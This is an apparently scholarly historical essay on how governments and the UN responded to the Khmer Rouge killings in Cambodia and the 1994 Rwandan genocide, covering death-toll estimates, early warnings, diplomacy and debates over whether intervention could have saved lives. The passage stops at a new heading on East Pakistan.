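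Khmer Rouge soldiers entered Phnom Penh on 17 April 1975 and ordered its roughly two million people to leave at once. The new government, which called the country Democratic Kampuchea, abolished money, private property and religious practice and put the population to work in rural cooperatives. The ECCC, the court that Cambodia set up with UN help to try the surviving Khmer Rouge leaders, described conditions at one dam site in the north-west in its *Summary of Judgement Case 002/02* (2018). People there worked long hours without rest days. Supervisors threatened to cut their food if they failed in their tasks, and killed some of them in front of the others. Hunger, overwork and untreated disease killed people across the country.

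The regime also executed people in large numbers. It began with the officers and officials of the old government, often with their wives and children, and went on to educated people, Buddhist monks, the Muslim Cham minority, ethnic Vietnamese and its own members. Most of the dead were Khmers, as were their killers, and many died for their politics or class, grounds the Genocide Convention does not cover. The court therefore convicted leaders of genocide only against minorities. It convicted Nuon Chea, the party's deputy leader, of genocide against the Vietnamese and the Cham, and Khieu Samphan, the head of state, of genocide against the Vietnamese. Khieu Samphan lost his appeal in September 2022 (Killean 2022, *Symposium on the ECCC*).

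Estimates of the death toll range from 741,000 to 3.3 million. The highest comes from the government that Vietnam installed, which added up reports from families without trying to remove duplicates. Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, worked forward from the 1962 census and backward from the 1998 census, and ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions about births, deaths and migration. The median was 1.9 million deaths beyond those that would have occurred anyway, or 21 per cent of the population at risk. The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.2 to 2.8 million. About 1.1 million of the deaths were violent, though that figure is uncertain too. The historian Ben Kiernan asked some 500 families about their dead and reached an estimate of 1.67 million, also 21 per cent of the population.

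The historian Henri Locard told The Cambodia Daily (*Expert Has New Numbers on Deaths Under KR*) that Heuveline's range was too wide to be meaningful, and he preferred a figure of about two million. But even the low end of the range is 13 per cent of the population.

### Refugees, reporters and doubters

The first warning came before the Khmer Rouge took power. In 1973 Kenneth Quinn, an American diplomat posted just across the border in Vietnam, climbed a hill and saw every Cambodian village in view on fire. He interviewed refugees and in February 1974 sent Washington a long report on forced collectivisation, attacks on religion and secret prisons. He later told ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, that nobody in the government accepted his analysis. Officials still assumed that Hanoi controlled the Cambodian communists, but Quinn had reported that the two were quarrelling.

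After April 1975 the Khmer Rouge regime expelled nearly all foreigners. Nine friendly communist states kept embassies in Phnom Penh, but their staff could not leave one short street without a minder. American intelligence intercepted radio orders to execute officers together with their families. Most other evidence came from refugees who had crossed a mined border into Thailand. Charles Twining, a Khmer-speaking diplomat at the American embassy in Bangkok, first visited the border in June 1975. He found the refugees' stories so hard to believe that he did not report on the visit, but by August he believed them. François Ponchaud, a French priest who had lived in Cambodia for ten years, compared refugee accounts with the regime's broadcasts, and in February 1976 *Le Monde* published his estimate of 800,000 dead. That May the national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told President Gerald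 Ford about the executions in a memo that the US Holocaust Memorial Museum cites.

The American government gave the early warnings about Cambodia, whereas in 1942 the State Department had treated news of the Holocaust as rumour. Much of the public did not believe the warnings. Ford's officials had predicted a bloodbath in March 1975 while asking Congress for more aid to Lon Nol, so the prediction sounded like an attempt to win the aid. They had also predicted a slaughter in Saigon, which did not happen when the city fell that April.

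Some opponents of the Vietnam War defended the Khmer Rouge or questioned reports of their atrocities. George Hildebrand and Gareth Porter, who ran an antiwar research centre in Washington, wrote that the Khmer Rouge had emptied Phnom Penh to feed its people, and Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman praised their book. In a June 1978 text on chomsky.info, Chomsky cited intellectuals' weakness for invented atrocity stories since the First World War and "many documented falsehoods" about Cambodia. He argued that even if the charges were true, they would not give the United States a right to use force. Ben Kiernan also objected at the time that nobody had evidence for the huge death tolls reported in the press. Amnesty International, which mostly worked on individual prisoners, distrusted refugees' accounts until 1978.

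Nobody could count the dead in a closed country, so the doubters had reason to question the numbers. But they were wrong to doubt the killing itself, which hundreds of refugees had described in consistent detail by 1977. Press coverage had also fallen. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together ran 126 stories on Cambodia in 1976, compared with more than 700 a year during the civil war.

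American officials mostly believed the reports, so doubt does not explain their government's response, though it did weaken public pressure. In June 1976 the State Department told its embassies that the accounts were too numerous to ignore, but that Washington wished to avoid appearing to lead a campaign against Cambodia. In July 1977 Richard Holbrooke, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, told Congress that journalists and scholars put the dead at between half a million and 1.2 million. He thought the United States should speak out, but was unsure what good it would do.

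### What governments said at the UN in 1978

Britain raised Cambodia's human rights violations at the UN Commission on Human Rights in March 1978, after pressure from the English churches. Evan Luard, the minister who went to Geneva, told reporters that Cambodia was "by far the worst" violator of human rights in the world, according to the press report *Britain accuses Cambodia of rights violations* (1978). Observers believed that no government had formally submitted such a complaint against a communist country to the commission before. According to a UN summary record, the draft resolution called for a special rapporteur to investigate thoroughly.

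The Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Syria opposed the proposal, and the commission settled for inviting comments and reconsidering the question a year later. Canada, Norway, Britain, the United States and two private organisations submitted about 1,000 pages of material, including refugees' testimony, according to a United Nations press release. Canada's submission used the word genocide. The regime responded by accusing imperialists of interfering in Cambodia's internal affairs.

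Waddington, in *A Very Diplomatic Response*, observes that the British have portrayed themselves as leading the opposition to the Khmer Rouge's abuses. Britain was the first member of the UN Commission on Human Rights to act, but it did so three years into the killing and asked only for an inquiry. In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter called the regime the worst violator of human rights in the world, but he took no action beyond the statement. When the commission returned to the subject in March 1979, two months after the Khmer Rouge lost power, it heard that these were the most serious events anywhere since Nazism.

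### Why governments stayed out

The United States had withdrawn its troops from Vietnam in 1973, and neither Ford nor Carter would consider sending them back to the region. The United States also gave the Khmer Rouge no aid that it could threaten to stop. But it could have denounced the regime sooner and more often. Officials argued that this would achieve nothing or provoke more killing, but nobody had tested either claim. The regime answered its foreign critics, sometimes at length, so it was not indifferent to criticism.

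China had far more influence over the Khmer Rouge. As the regime's patron, it supplied advisers, weapons and the only regular air link to the outside world. In early 1978 it reportedly sent 100 light tanks, 200 anti-tank missiles and more than a dozen fighter aircraft. It could also veto sanctions or the use of force in the Security Council.

China backed the Khmer Rouge largely because of its quarrel with the Soviet Union. The two communist powers, allies in the 1950s, were now enemies competing for influence in Indochina. Vietnam increasingly depended on Moscow, and China wanted a friendly government on Vietnam's other side. The United States also preferred China to the Soviet Union. In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told Thailand's foreign minister that the Khmer Rouge were "murderous thugs" but that the United States would be friends with them because it needed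 a barrier against Vietnam. Maddox quotes the conversation as evidence of discreet American support. Carter, who wanted full diplomatic relations with China, did not protest against its arms deliveries. The two countries established relations on 1 January 1979. The United States did not press China to restrain Pol Pot, the Khmer Rouge leader, and nobody knows whether China could have made him kill fewer people.

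### McGovern's proposal

In August 1978 Senator George McGovern asked State Department officials at a Senate hearing why no one was considering an international force to stop what he called "a clear case of genocide". McGovern had run for president in 1972 as an opponent of the Vietnam War. He saw no contradiction between opposing that war and calling for intervention in Cambodia, because he thought the American war had helped the Khmer Rouge to power and left the United States with a duty to the regime's victims. He also expected the regime to fall quickly, because he believed a small group of fanatics could have little popular support. A year earlier, the conservative columnist William F. Buckley had suggested an Asian force for the same purpose.

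Douglas Pike, a Foreign Service officer and Indochina specialist, answered that Cambodian troops were fighting well against Vietnam and that an outside army would have to occupy every village. Robert Oakley, a deputy assistant secretary of state, said military intervention was not a live option. The State Department later added that it knew of no international support for McGovern's plan. *The Wall Street Journal* called his position mind-boggling. Religious News Service's *Religious Groups Score Cambodia for Three-Year 'Reign of Terror'* (1978) called the proposal a jolting reminder of the horrors in Cambodia, while Christianity Today's *Indifference to Cambodia* found the silence that followed more surprising than the proposal itself. The Khmer Rouge sent McGovern an angry letter. In October, eighty senators asked the administration to take Cambodia to the Security Council, without success.

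McGovern and Pike were each partly right. Vietnam took Phnom Penh in two weeks, but then needed a large garrison for ten years to keep the Khmer Rouge from returning. McGovern had mainly hoped to shock people into discussing Cambodia, and he did not explain how to get around China's veto.

### Vietnam's invasion

The Khmer Rouge and the Vietnamese communists, former allies, began fighting within weeks of their victories. The court judgment excerpted in Siebert's *ECCC, Detention Sites in Cambodia* dates the first clashes to May 1975, over islands that both countries claimed. Vietnam had occupied one group of the islands by early June. Skirmishes continued on land through 1976, and in 1977 the Khmer Rouge began major raids into southern Vietnam. Late that year Vietnam sent tens of thousands of troops into the Cambodian province of Svay Rieng, and on 31 December Cambodia broke off relations.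 The Vietnamese withdrew a week later, but both sides kept crossing the border. In April 1978 Khmer Rouge soldiers massacred more than 3,000 civilians in the Vietnamese village of Ba Chúc.

This half-measure may have made things worse for Cambodians. Tufts University's *Introducing the case studies* cites Kiernan, who places the most horrific slaughter in the regime's last six months, in the areas bordering Vietnam. There the leadership was purging people it suspected of siding with the enemy. Some local commanders fled to Vietnam and asked for help.

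During 1978 Vietnam prepared by training Cambodian defectors, broadcasting extracts from Ponchaud's book and, in November, signing a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union. By then the Cambodian regime was admitting a few foreign visitors. Its main purpose, according to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Inside Cambodia*, was to spread its claim that Vietnam meant to take over the country. Washington knew that an invasion was likely and urged Hanoi to go through the UN instead. In a secret cable in August, the American ambassador in Bangkok had written that nobody would miss Pol Pot, but that keeping Cambodia free of Vietnamese control mattered to the United States.

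On 25 December 1978, about 100,000 Vietnamese troops and perhaps 20,000 Cambodian rebels attacked the Khmer Rouge. They took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979, and its leaders fled toward Thailand. Vietnam set up a new government under Heng Samrin, a former Khmer Rouge officer. The mass killing stopped, but people continued to go hungry.

Hanoi justified the invasion as self-defence against Cambodian attacks backed by China, and said that Cambodians had overthrown Pol Pot in a separate uprising. It emphasised the regime's crimes more as evidence of them emerged. Self-defence was probably its main motive. Vietnam had tolerated the killing while the two governments were still talking, and had long joined the Soviet Union in obstructing investigation of it. It invaded when it faced raids from the west and a hostile China to the north. The invasion saved Cambodian lives, but Vietnam's earlier conduct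 and the timing of the invasion made other governments less inclined to accept rescue as the reason.

China retaliated on 17 February 1979 by invading northern Vietnam. China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, had said Vietnam needed to be taught a lesson. Chinese troops captured several provincial capitals and left by mid-March. By most estimates, the fighting killed tens of thousands of people. Vietnam kept its army in Cambodia until 1989.

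### Who should hold Cambodia's seat

In the Security Council in January 1979, Sihanouk spoke for the Khmer Rouge government that the Vietnamese had just driven out, although it had kept him confined in Phnom Penh for most of its rule. The Soviet Union, which had opposed an inquiry ten months earlier, accused the Khmer Rouge of open genocide. The United States conceded that the regime had abused human rights but denied that this justified an invasion. China did not discuss the abuses. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on foreign forces to leave Cambodia, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

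The General Assembly then had to decide which government represented Cambodia. On 21 September 1979 it voted 71 to 35, with 34 abstentions, to accept the Khmer Rouge delegation. In November it voted 91 to 21 to call for foreign forces to withdraw. Maddox points out that in this resolution the Assembly deeply regretted the armed intervention but did not mention genocide. The Assembly continued to seat Democratic Kampuchea year after year. From 1982 the delegation represented a coalition of the Khmer Rouge, Sihanouk and a non-communist party, in which the Khmer Rouge remained in charge of foreign affairs.

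Critics conclude that outsiders punished Vietnam, the one power that had ended the killing. Crimes of War attributes the votes to Cold War politics, because Western governments preferred to see the Khmer Rouge hold Cambodia's UN seat rather than a government friendly to Vietnam and the Soviet Union. Western countries and Japan also cut aid to Vietnam, and China sent weapons through Thailand to rebuild the Khmer Rouge army.

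Governments that voted with the majority said they were defending the rule against invasion. Portugal's delegate told the Security Council that no social or political consideration could justify one state invading another. Small countries with strong neighbours had good reason to agree. Vietnam's neighbours in South-East Asia, which led the campaign in the Assembly, also faced an occupying army near the Thai border and a government in Phnom Penh that depended on it. Vietnam kept its army in Cambodia for a decade, though a state that invades to stop a massacre can leave once the killing ends.

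This argument supports the demand for withdrawal, but not the decision to let the Khmer Rouge keep Cambodia's seat. The Assembly could have condemned the occupation and left the seat empty. Some delegations proposed leaving it empty in 1979, and the UN did so in 1997 after a coup in Cambodia. Governments also applied the rule unevenly. The Assembly passed no resolution against China's attack on Vietnam, and in 1979 it seated without dispute the Ugandan government that Tanzanian troops had helped to install. Cambodia was treated differently because China, the United States and Thailand all wanted to weaken Vietnam, and the Khmer Rouge had the largest army fighting it.

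## Rwanda, 1994

From 7 April to mid-July 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least half a million people from the Tutsi minority, along with Hutu politicians who opposed them. The UN already had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country. Two weeks into the killing, the Security Council voted to withdraw most of them. It later voted to send more, but few had arrived by the time Tutsi-led rebels won the civil war and ended the genocide.

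### The UN force and the January cable

Tutsi had held a privileged position under Belgian rule. Hutu leaders took power around independence in 1962, and repeated massacres drove many Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), an army made up mainly of Tutsi exiles, invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, agreed at Arusha, Tanzania, in August 1993 to share power with the RPF and the Hutu opposition parties. Both sides asked for an international force to oversee the agreement.

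In 1999 an independent inquiry for the United Nations, led by the former Swedish prime minister Ingvar Carlsson, reconstructed how the force was planned. A team under the Canadian general Roméo Dallaire estimated that it needed 4,500 troops. The American delegation had suggested 100, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. UN officials asked for 2,548. On 5 October 1993 the Security Council created the UN Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), which Dallaire went on to command, but left out a proposal that the force help collect weapons. Nobody had shown Dallaire a UN investigator's report, published that August, which discussed whether attacks on Tutsi already amounted to genocide. He told the inquiry he would have reconsidered his troop numbers if he had read it.

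On 11 January 1994 Dallaire cabled New York about an informant who trained the Interahamwe, the ruling party's militia. The informant said he had orders to register all the Tutsi in Kigali, the capital, and suspected that the purpose was to exterminate them. He said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes, and described a plan to kill some Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw its troops. In return for protection, he offered to lead UNAMIR to a cache of at least 135 weapons. Dallaire planned to raid the cache within 36 hours, though he warned that it might be a trap.

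Kofi Annan, who ran the UN's peacekeeping department, and his deputy Iqbal Riza forbade the raid because it went beyond UNAMIR's mandate. They wanted to avoid "a course of action that might lead to the use of force". They told Dallaire and the UN's civilian representative, Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, to take the information to Habyarimana and to the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. Habyarimana said he knew nothing about it. The head of his party reportedly ordered his men to hand out the weapons faster.

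The informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, was an imperfect witness. *The Rwanda "Genocide Fax"* (Dobbs, 2014) reports that his superiors suspected him of selling militia weapons for his own profit, and that he later joined the RPF. Judges at the UN's tribunal for Rwanda doubted that his orders covered every Tutsi in Kigali. But he showed a peacekeeper about 50 rifles at the party's headquarters and more than 100 at another site.

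Seizing 135 weapons would probably not have prevented the genocide, because the government had imported about 20,000 rifles and 500,000 machetes in the previous two years. Annan's department made a more serious mistake by not telling the Security Council about the cable. Human Rights Watch's *International Responsibility* argues that members such as New Zealand and the Czech Republic, which pressed for action in late April, might have done so months earlier if they had known.

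Dallaire and Booh-Booh kept asking for permission to seize weapons, but UN headquarters would only let them help the Rwandan police do so, and the police tipped off the militias. In February Belgium asked for a stronger mandate, but the United States and Britain refused. UN officials and diplomats meanwhile threatened to withdraw UNAMIR if the parties did not form the government agreed at Arusha. The threat was a poor one because the Hutu extremists wanted the peacekeepers to leave.

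### From the plane crash to the April vote

On the evening of 6 April a missile brought down Habyarimana's plane as it approached Kigali, killing him and the president of Burundi. Who fired it is still disputed. The Presidential Guard set up the first roadblock within an hour. The next morning soldiers murdered the prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, a moderate Hutu, and captured the peacekeepers guarding her. They let the Ghanaians go and killed the ten Belgians, much as Turatsinze had predicted. Soldiers and militiamen worked through lists of opposition politicians and killed Tutsi in their homes and at roadblocks. The RPF resumed the war the same day.

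In most of the country Tutsi fled to churches, schools and stadiums. Crowds with machetes and clubs surrounded these refuges, but the people inside could often hold out for several days by throwing stones. Then soldiers or police arrived with grenades and rifles. By 21 April they had destroyed most of the refuges.

From 9 April, about 1,000 French, Belgian and Italian soldiers flew into Kigali to evacuate foreigners. The UN told Dallaire to help them and allowed him to exceed his mandate if evacuating foreigners required it. On 11 April, about ninety Belgian peacekeepers left a technical school in Kigali where some 2,000 Rwandans had taken refuge with them. Militiamen and soldiers waiting outside killed more than a thousand of the people left behind.

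Willy Claes, the Belgian foreign minister, told UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali on 12 April that Belgium was withdrawing and that all of UNAMIR should leave. Nigeria proposed strengthening the force instead. On 19 April Human Rights Watch estimated that 100,000 people were dead and called the killing genocide. Two days later the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270 soldiers. Dallaire kept about 500 anyway.

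### The second force and the rebel victory

On 29 April Boutros-Ghali asked the Council to reconsider, saying that some 200,000 people had died. On 17 May the Council voted to enlarge UNAMIR to 5,500 troops and imposed an arms embargo. Rwanda held one of the Council's elected seats and voted against the embargo. Its representative attended the discussions of how to respond to his own government, and no member asked for his removal.

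The vote produced very few soldiers, and by 25 July the force had only 550. Several African governments were willing to send troops if someone else equipped them. On 19 May the UN asked the United States for fifty armoured personnel carriers. *Bystanders to Genocide* (Power, 2001) describes a month of argument over the lease, the shipping costs and whether the vehicles should have wheels or tracks. An American diplomat recalled in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2019) that officials at one meeting discussed what colour to paint them. The carriers reached Africa after the genocide was over, without radios or heavy machine guns.

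The RPF also slowed outside intervention. It was winning and feared a new UN force would get in its way. On 29 April it declared the genocide "almost completed", while about 100,000 Tutsi in government territory were still waiting for rescue.

In June France offered to send troops until the enlarged UNAMIR was ready. The Council approved Operation Turquoise on 22 June by ten votes to none, with five abstentions. About 2,500 French soldiers set up a protected zone in the south-west. The RPF took Kigali on 4 July and controlled the rest of the country by 18 July. More than a million people, mostly Hutu, fled to Zaire. Many of the killers went with them and used the refugee camps as bases.

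Estimates of the death toll differ by several hundred thousand. Carlsson's inquiry put the total at about 800,000, including Hutu victims, and the Rwandan government says more than a million. The political scientist Alan Kuperman, in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*, puts Tutsi deaths at 500,000. He estimated from the 1991 census that about 650,000 Tutsi lived in Rwanda in early 1994, and subtracted the 150,000 survivors whom aid organisations identified. Some accounts assume a Tutsi population of a million, which would mean about 850,000 Tutsi deaths. Estimates of Hutu deaths in the genocide and the war range from 10,000 to well over 100,000.

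### Washington after Somalia

On 3 October 1993, Somali militiamen in Mogadishu killed eighteen American soldiers whose mission had started as famine relief. President Bill Clinton promised to bring the troops home within six months. Two days after the battle, the United States reluctantly voted to create UNAMIR, but it had already made clear that it would not send soldiers.

Power interviewed sixty American officials and read hundreds of pages of declassified documents. She found that officials, especially in the Defense Department, feared that a small foreign force would get into trouble and the United States would have to rescue it, as it had tried to do in Somalia after Pakistani peacekeepers were attacked. This fear explains why the United States opposed reinforcements even from other countries. On 15 April Secretary of State Warren Christopher instructed Madeleine Albright, the American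 ambassador to the UN, to demand that all the peacekeepers leave. The National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents, calls this cable the "bombshell". Some African governments objected, as did Albright, and the United States settled for the cut to 270.

On 3 May the Clinton administration published new rules on peacekeeping, known as PDD-25. They listed sixteen factors: seven to consider before the United States voted for a UN mission, six before Americans took part and three if they were likely to fight. Officials had to ask whether American interests were at stake, whether the cost was acceptable, whether there was a working ceasefire and how the mission would end. Richard Clarke, the White House official in charge of the rules, said he was trying to save peacekeeping. The United States paid almost a third of the cost of UN peacekeeping, and Congress was tired of paying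 it.

The rules made some sense for ordinary peacekeeping but were badly suited to a genocide, because waiting for a ceasefire meant letting the killers continue. Clarke and the military chiefs questioned Dallaire's plan to land troops in Kigali and move outward. They preferred protected zones along the border, which would have kept American pilots out of Rwanda. Dallaire objected that most Tutsi could not get past the roadblocks to reach the zones. Clinton never called a meeting of his senior advisers about the killings.

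American officials also avoided the word "genocide". A Defense Department paper of 1 May warned that a finding of genocide could commit the government to "actually 'do something'". Susan Rice, then a White House aide, reportedly asked how using the word and doing nothing would affect the November elections. She later said she did not remember this. On 21 May Christopher allowed diplomats to say that "acts of genocide" had occurred, and on 10 June he said he had no objection to calling the killings genocide. Other governments were just as cautious. In June China objected to using the word in a Council resolution, and the members agreed on "acts of genocide" instead.

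The officials' legal worry was partly mistaken. The Genocide Convention does not oblige any state to send troops, and under the 2007 judgment on Srebrenica, a government that knows of a serious risk of genocide has a duty to prevent it, whatever word it uses. The officials probably avoided the word more because naming a genocide and then doing nothing would have embarrassed them.

### Belgium and the UN Secretariat

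Belgium had supplied UNAMIR's best troops, and the murder of ten of them turned Belgian opinion against the mission. The government had a reasonable complaint, since other countries had refused the stronger mandate it wanted in February. But it also campaigned for the other contingents to leave. Claes asked Christopher for "cover" because Belgium did not want to be seen pulling out alone. Dallaire had expected the Belgians to stay even if they took casualties, while the Hutu extremists correctly expected them to leave.

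Michael Barnett, a political scientist who worked at the American mission to the UN in 1994, wrote the best-known account of how UN officials thought. He argues that they had come to treat neutrality and the consent of the parties as ends in themselves. These rules suited a mission overseeing a peace agreement, but officials kept applying them after one of the parties began to exterminate civilians. They also feared that another failure after Somalia would end peacekeeping. E-IR's *The Failures of Bystanders to Prevent or Stop the Genocide in Rwanda* quotes one official who told Barnett that he had been "more committed to the survival of the UN" than to the Rwandans.

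The inquiry's evidence supports Barnett's argument about neutrality. UN officials and Council members spent most of April seeking a ceasefire between the army and the RPF. In a statement on 15 April, the Council president called a ceasefire the immediate priority and did not mention the massacres. The RPF would not stop fighting while the killing continued, and the government said it could not stop the killing until the war was over.

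But the pressure on UN officials was real. The U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the United States and other permanent members were urging them daily to avoid another Somalia. Carlsson's inquiry concluded that the officials were probably right that the Council would have rejected a larger force in 1993. The great powers also had their own sources in Rwanda, so the information UN officials withheld mattered most to the smaller members, who relied on them. Because the officials expected the Council to refuse, they withheld some of the information that might have changed its mind.

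Boutros-Ghali's record was mixed. In early 1994 he repeatedly threatened to withdraw UNAMIR. In April he urged Nigeria's ambassador to get African leaders to write letters opposing a withdrawal, but his written report to the Council listed three options without recommending one. He later said his spokesman had stated his preference for a stronger mandate. In late May he called the killing genocide and said "I have failed", according to Kolodziej's *The Great Powers and Genocide* (2000).

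### France as patron

France had more influence over the Rwandan government than any other outside power. When the RPF invaded in 1990, France sent 300 soldiers and Belgium 535, officially to protect their citizens, while Zaire sent about 1,000 to fight, according to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland. France then became Habyarimana's main military supporter. French officials did not want a pro-French government to fall to rebels based in English-speaking Uganda. Some also considered the government democratic simply because it was drawn from the Hutu majority.

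France kept backing the new government when the genocide began. In late April, when most governments refused to receive Rwanda's envoys, French leaders met a delegation that included the head of the most violently anti-Tutsi party. About two weeks later, a senior French official told a visiting Rwandan officer that France had just sent communications equipment. He said more help might follow if Rwanda could end the bad publicity about the killings. Radio Mille Collines (RTLM), the extremist station, then told its listeners that French aid was coming on condition that there were "no more cadavers visible on the roads".

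Operation Turquoise saved people but also helped the killers. Human Rights Watch says that French soldiers rescued 15,000 to 17,000 people, and that France also hoped to preserve some territory for the defeated government. At Bisesero, in the western hills, some soldiers were slow to help Tutsi survivors because they believed official claims that the survivors were RPF infiltrators. Officials who had organised massacres kept their posts in the French zone, and French troops let them escape to Zaire.

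In 2021 a commission of historians led by Vincent Duclert, appointed by President Emmanuel Macron, concluded from French state archives that France bore "heavy and overwhelming" responsibilities. It found that President François Mitterrand and a small group of advisers had backed a racist government and disregarded warnings, some from French officials. It found no evidence that France had been an accomplice in the sense of wanting to help carry out a genocide.

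The broadcast about corpses shows that Rwanda's leaders paid attention to what France wanted, and that a complaint about publicity led them to hide the killing. France never threatened to end all support unless the killing itself stopped, so nobody knows whether such a threat would have worked.

### Whether 5,000 troops could have stopped it

Dallaire said that with about 5,000 good troops and the right mandate he could have prevented most of the killing. In January 1997 a panel of senior officers met at Georgetown University to examine this claim. *Preventing Genocide* (Feil 1998), the report on their work, largely supports it. The report concludes that 5,000 soldiers with modern equipment, most of them from one country, could have changed the outcome if they had arrived between 7 and 21 April.

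Dallaire's plan needed five battalions. Two would land in Kigali, secure the city and silence the extremist radio. A third would drive in from Uganda and move down the eastern side of the country. The last two would secure the north-west and west, and troops would then spread into the south. Dallaire expected the RPF to stop fighting once the massacres ended. Some of the officers doubted this, since the RPF was winning. They also thought that soldiers would find it hard to tell killers from victims. They wanted to land the whole force at once and stop all violence, including the RPF's advance, but agreed that about 5,000 troops would be enough. The officers thought that an intervention after late April would have needed a far larger force, because the killing had spread to the countryside.

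Kuperman thinks this view is wrong about how the genocide unfolded. Killing began almost at once in most of Rwanda, and by his estimate about 250,000 Tutsi were dead by 21 April, an average of some 17,000 a day. He also argues that Clinton could not have known about a nationwide genocide until about 20 April, and he starts his calculation from an order given then.

His largest option is an American force of about 15,000, with 200 helicopters and some 26,550 tons of equipment. Kigali and Entebbe, the nearest large airport in Uganda, could handle only a limited number of aircraft. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, the airlift alone would take 33 days, and the whole force would need about 40 days to arrive. Soldiers could seize Kigali airport after four days and control the capital after two weeks. They could stop most of the killing in the countryside in the fourth or fifth week. He also worked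 out two smaller options.

| Option | Force | When large-scale killing stops | Tutsi saved | Share of 500,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | About 15,000 troops | 15–25 May | 125,000 | 25% |
| South and west only | 6,000 troops | 11 May, in that area | 100,000 | 20% |
| Air power | Aircraft from neighbouring countries | No fixed date | 75,000 | 15% |

The estimate for air power is the weakest, because it simply assumes that aircraft could have prevented half of the killing that remained.

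Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda who advised Human Rights Watch, rejected the starting date in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda* (2000). She wrote that American officials knew by 8 April that extremists had seized power, soldiers were killing Tutsi and the violence had spread beyond Kigali. Power also found early warnings. Joyce Leader, the deputy head of the American embassy, said that by the morning after the crash she knew about the systematic killing of Tutsi. A Defense Department memo of 11 April predicted hundreds of thousands of deaths unless the two sides returned to the peace process.

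In his reply to Des Forges, Kuperman pointed out that she had not used the word genocide in her own article of 17 April. Newspapers were still describing a civil war, mostly in Kigali, and on 18 April *The New York Times* reported only 20,000 deaths. Probably nobody in Washington understood the full scale of the killing in the first week. But officials knew enough about the killers' intentions to start preparing a force without waiting for proof that the massacres were nationwide.

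An earlier start would have made less difference than this argument suggests. If Clinton had ordered an intervention on 8 April, American troops on Kuperman's timetable would still not have reached much of the countryside until early May. Kuperman estimates that about 350,000 Tutsi were dead by the end of April. Acting earlier might have saved tens of thousands more people, but most of the victims would still have died. Des Forges also accused Kuperman of exaggerating the speed of the killing, yet she wrote in her own book that hundreds of thousands of Tutsi had been killed within two weeks.

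It is harder to say whether soldiers in Kigali could have slowed the killing in places they had not reached. Des Forges and Human Rights Watch think so, because the genocide was centrally organised and many Rwandans who hesitated at first joined in when they saw that no outside power would oppose it. One of Feil's panellists, who had been in Rwanda at the time, said the extremists began in earnest only after they saw the peacekeepers protecting themselves. Kuperman expects the opposite, because the organisers were already guilty and had little to gain by stopping halfway. Militias did hurry to kill the remaining Tutsi when the RPF came near.

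Two southern prefectures, Butare and Gitarama, offer some support for the first view. Butare's Tutsi prefect kept it fairly calm until the government removed him on 18 April, and tens of thousands of people died there within days. Gitarama's authorities largely resisted the killing until government forces arrived around the 21st. A government fighting foreign troops in the capital might not have been able to force these areas to join in. This is speculative, but more realistic than Feil's idea that an early force could have kept the killing out of the countryside as a whole.

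### Cheaper options

More than 4,500 soldiers who might have helped were already in Rwanda or close by. Dallaire had about 2,500 peacekeepers, and the evacuation brought in another 1,000 troops. Belgium had 800 in reserve in Kenya, and 300 American marines were waiting in Burundi. Both Dallaire and Luc Marchal, the commander of the Belgian peacekeepers, believed that a combined force could have stopped the killing in the capital.

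The operation would have been risky. The Rwandan army had about 7,000 soldiers near Kigali, though only 1,500 to 2,000 of them and about 2,000 militiamen did most of the killing there. The RPF had threatened to attack foreign troops who stayed longer than the evacuation required. Many of the peacekeepers lacked basic equipment, and Carlsson's inquiry found that UNAMIR was already close to paralysis. But the inquiry also judged that a force of 2,500 should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres at the start.

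Keeping the peacekeepers in place would have been much easier, and there is strong evidence that it would have saved lives. About 500 stayed, and Power estimates that they protected about 25,000 people. Ten peacekeepers and four observers helped guard several hundred people at the Hôtel des Mille Collines. Killers were usually unwilling to massacre large groups in front of foreigners, though they often took people away in small numbers and shot them elsewhere. Clarke defended the withdrawal by wrongly saying that the remaining force could do nothing to help.

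Dallaire and some State Department officials also wanted to silence RTLM, which broadcast the names and addresses of people to kill. The United States had an aircraft that could jam the signal for about $8,500 an hour. The Defense Department called jamming expensive and ineffective, and State Department lawyers objected on the grounds of broadcasting agreements and free speech. Kuperman doubts that jamming would have achieved much, because the army had its own communications and officials forced many people to take part. Des Forges answered that the army's radio did not broadcast to civilians, so jamming would have stopped the organisers from giving the population orders directly. Jamming would probably have made it harder to track down particular victims, but would hardly have stopped the attacks on churches and schools, which local officials and soldiers led in person.

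Governments could also have condemned the killing by name and warned that they would never fund those responsible. Rwanda depended on foreign aid, and its leaders reacted to criticism. After complaints from the United States, they ordered local officials to bring the killings under control and keep them out of sight. Phone calls from abroad twice stopped attacks on the Mille Collines. These successes were small, but they took almost no effort, and few governments tried such measures in the first weeks.

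The best opportunity came before the genocide. Kuperman himself thinks that about 3,500 more well-equipped troops in Kigali, with authority to seize weapons without the Rwandan police, would have had a good chance of preventing it. Rwanda's government would probably have agreed, because moderate Hutu still dominated the cabinet. Belgium asked for reinforcements in January and February 1994, but the United States and Britain blocked the request before it came to a vote, citing the cost and the danger to peacekeepers.

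## Outsiders who did act, from East Pakistan to East Timor

Between 1971 and 1999, India, Tanzania, NATO and Australia sent forces to places where a government or its allies were killing civilians. In most cases the killing stopped within months, though in Kosovo it first became much worse and in Uganda a later government resumed it. Few of them acted quickly, and each had its own interests at stake.

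### India in East Pakistan

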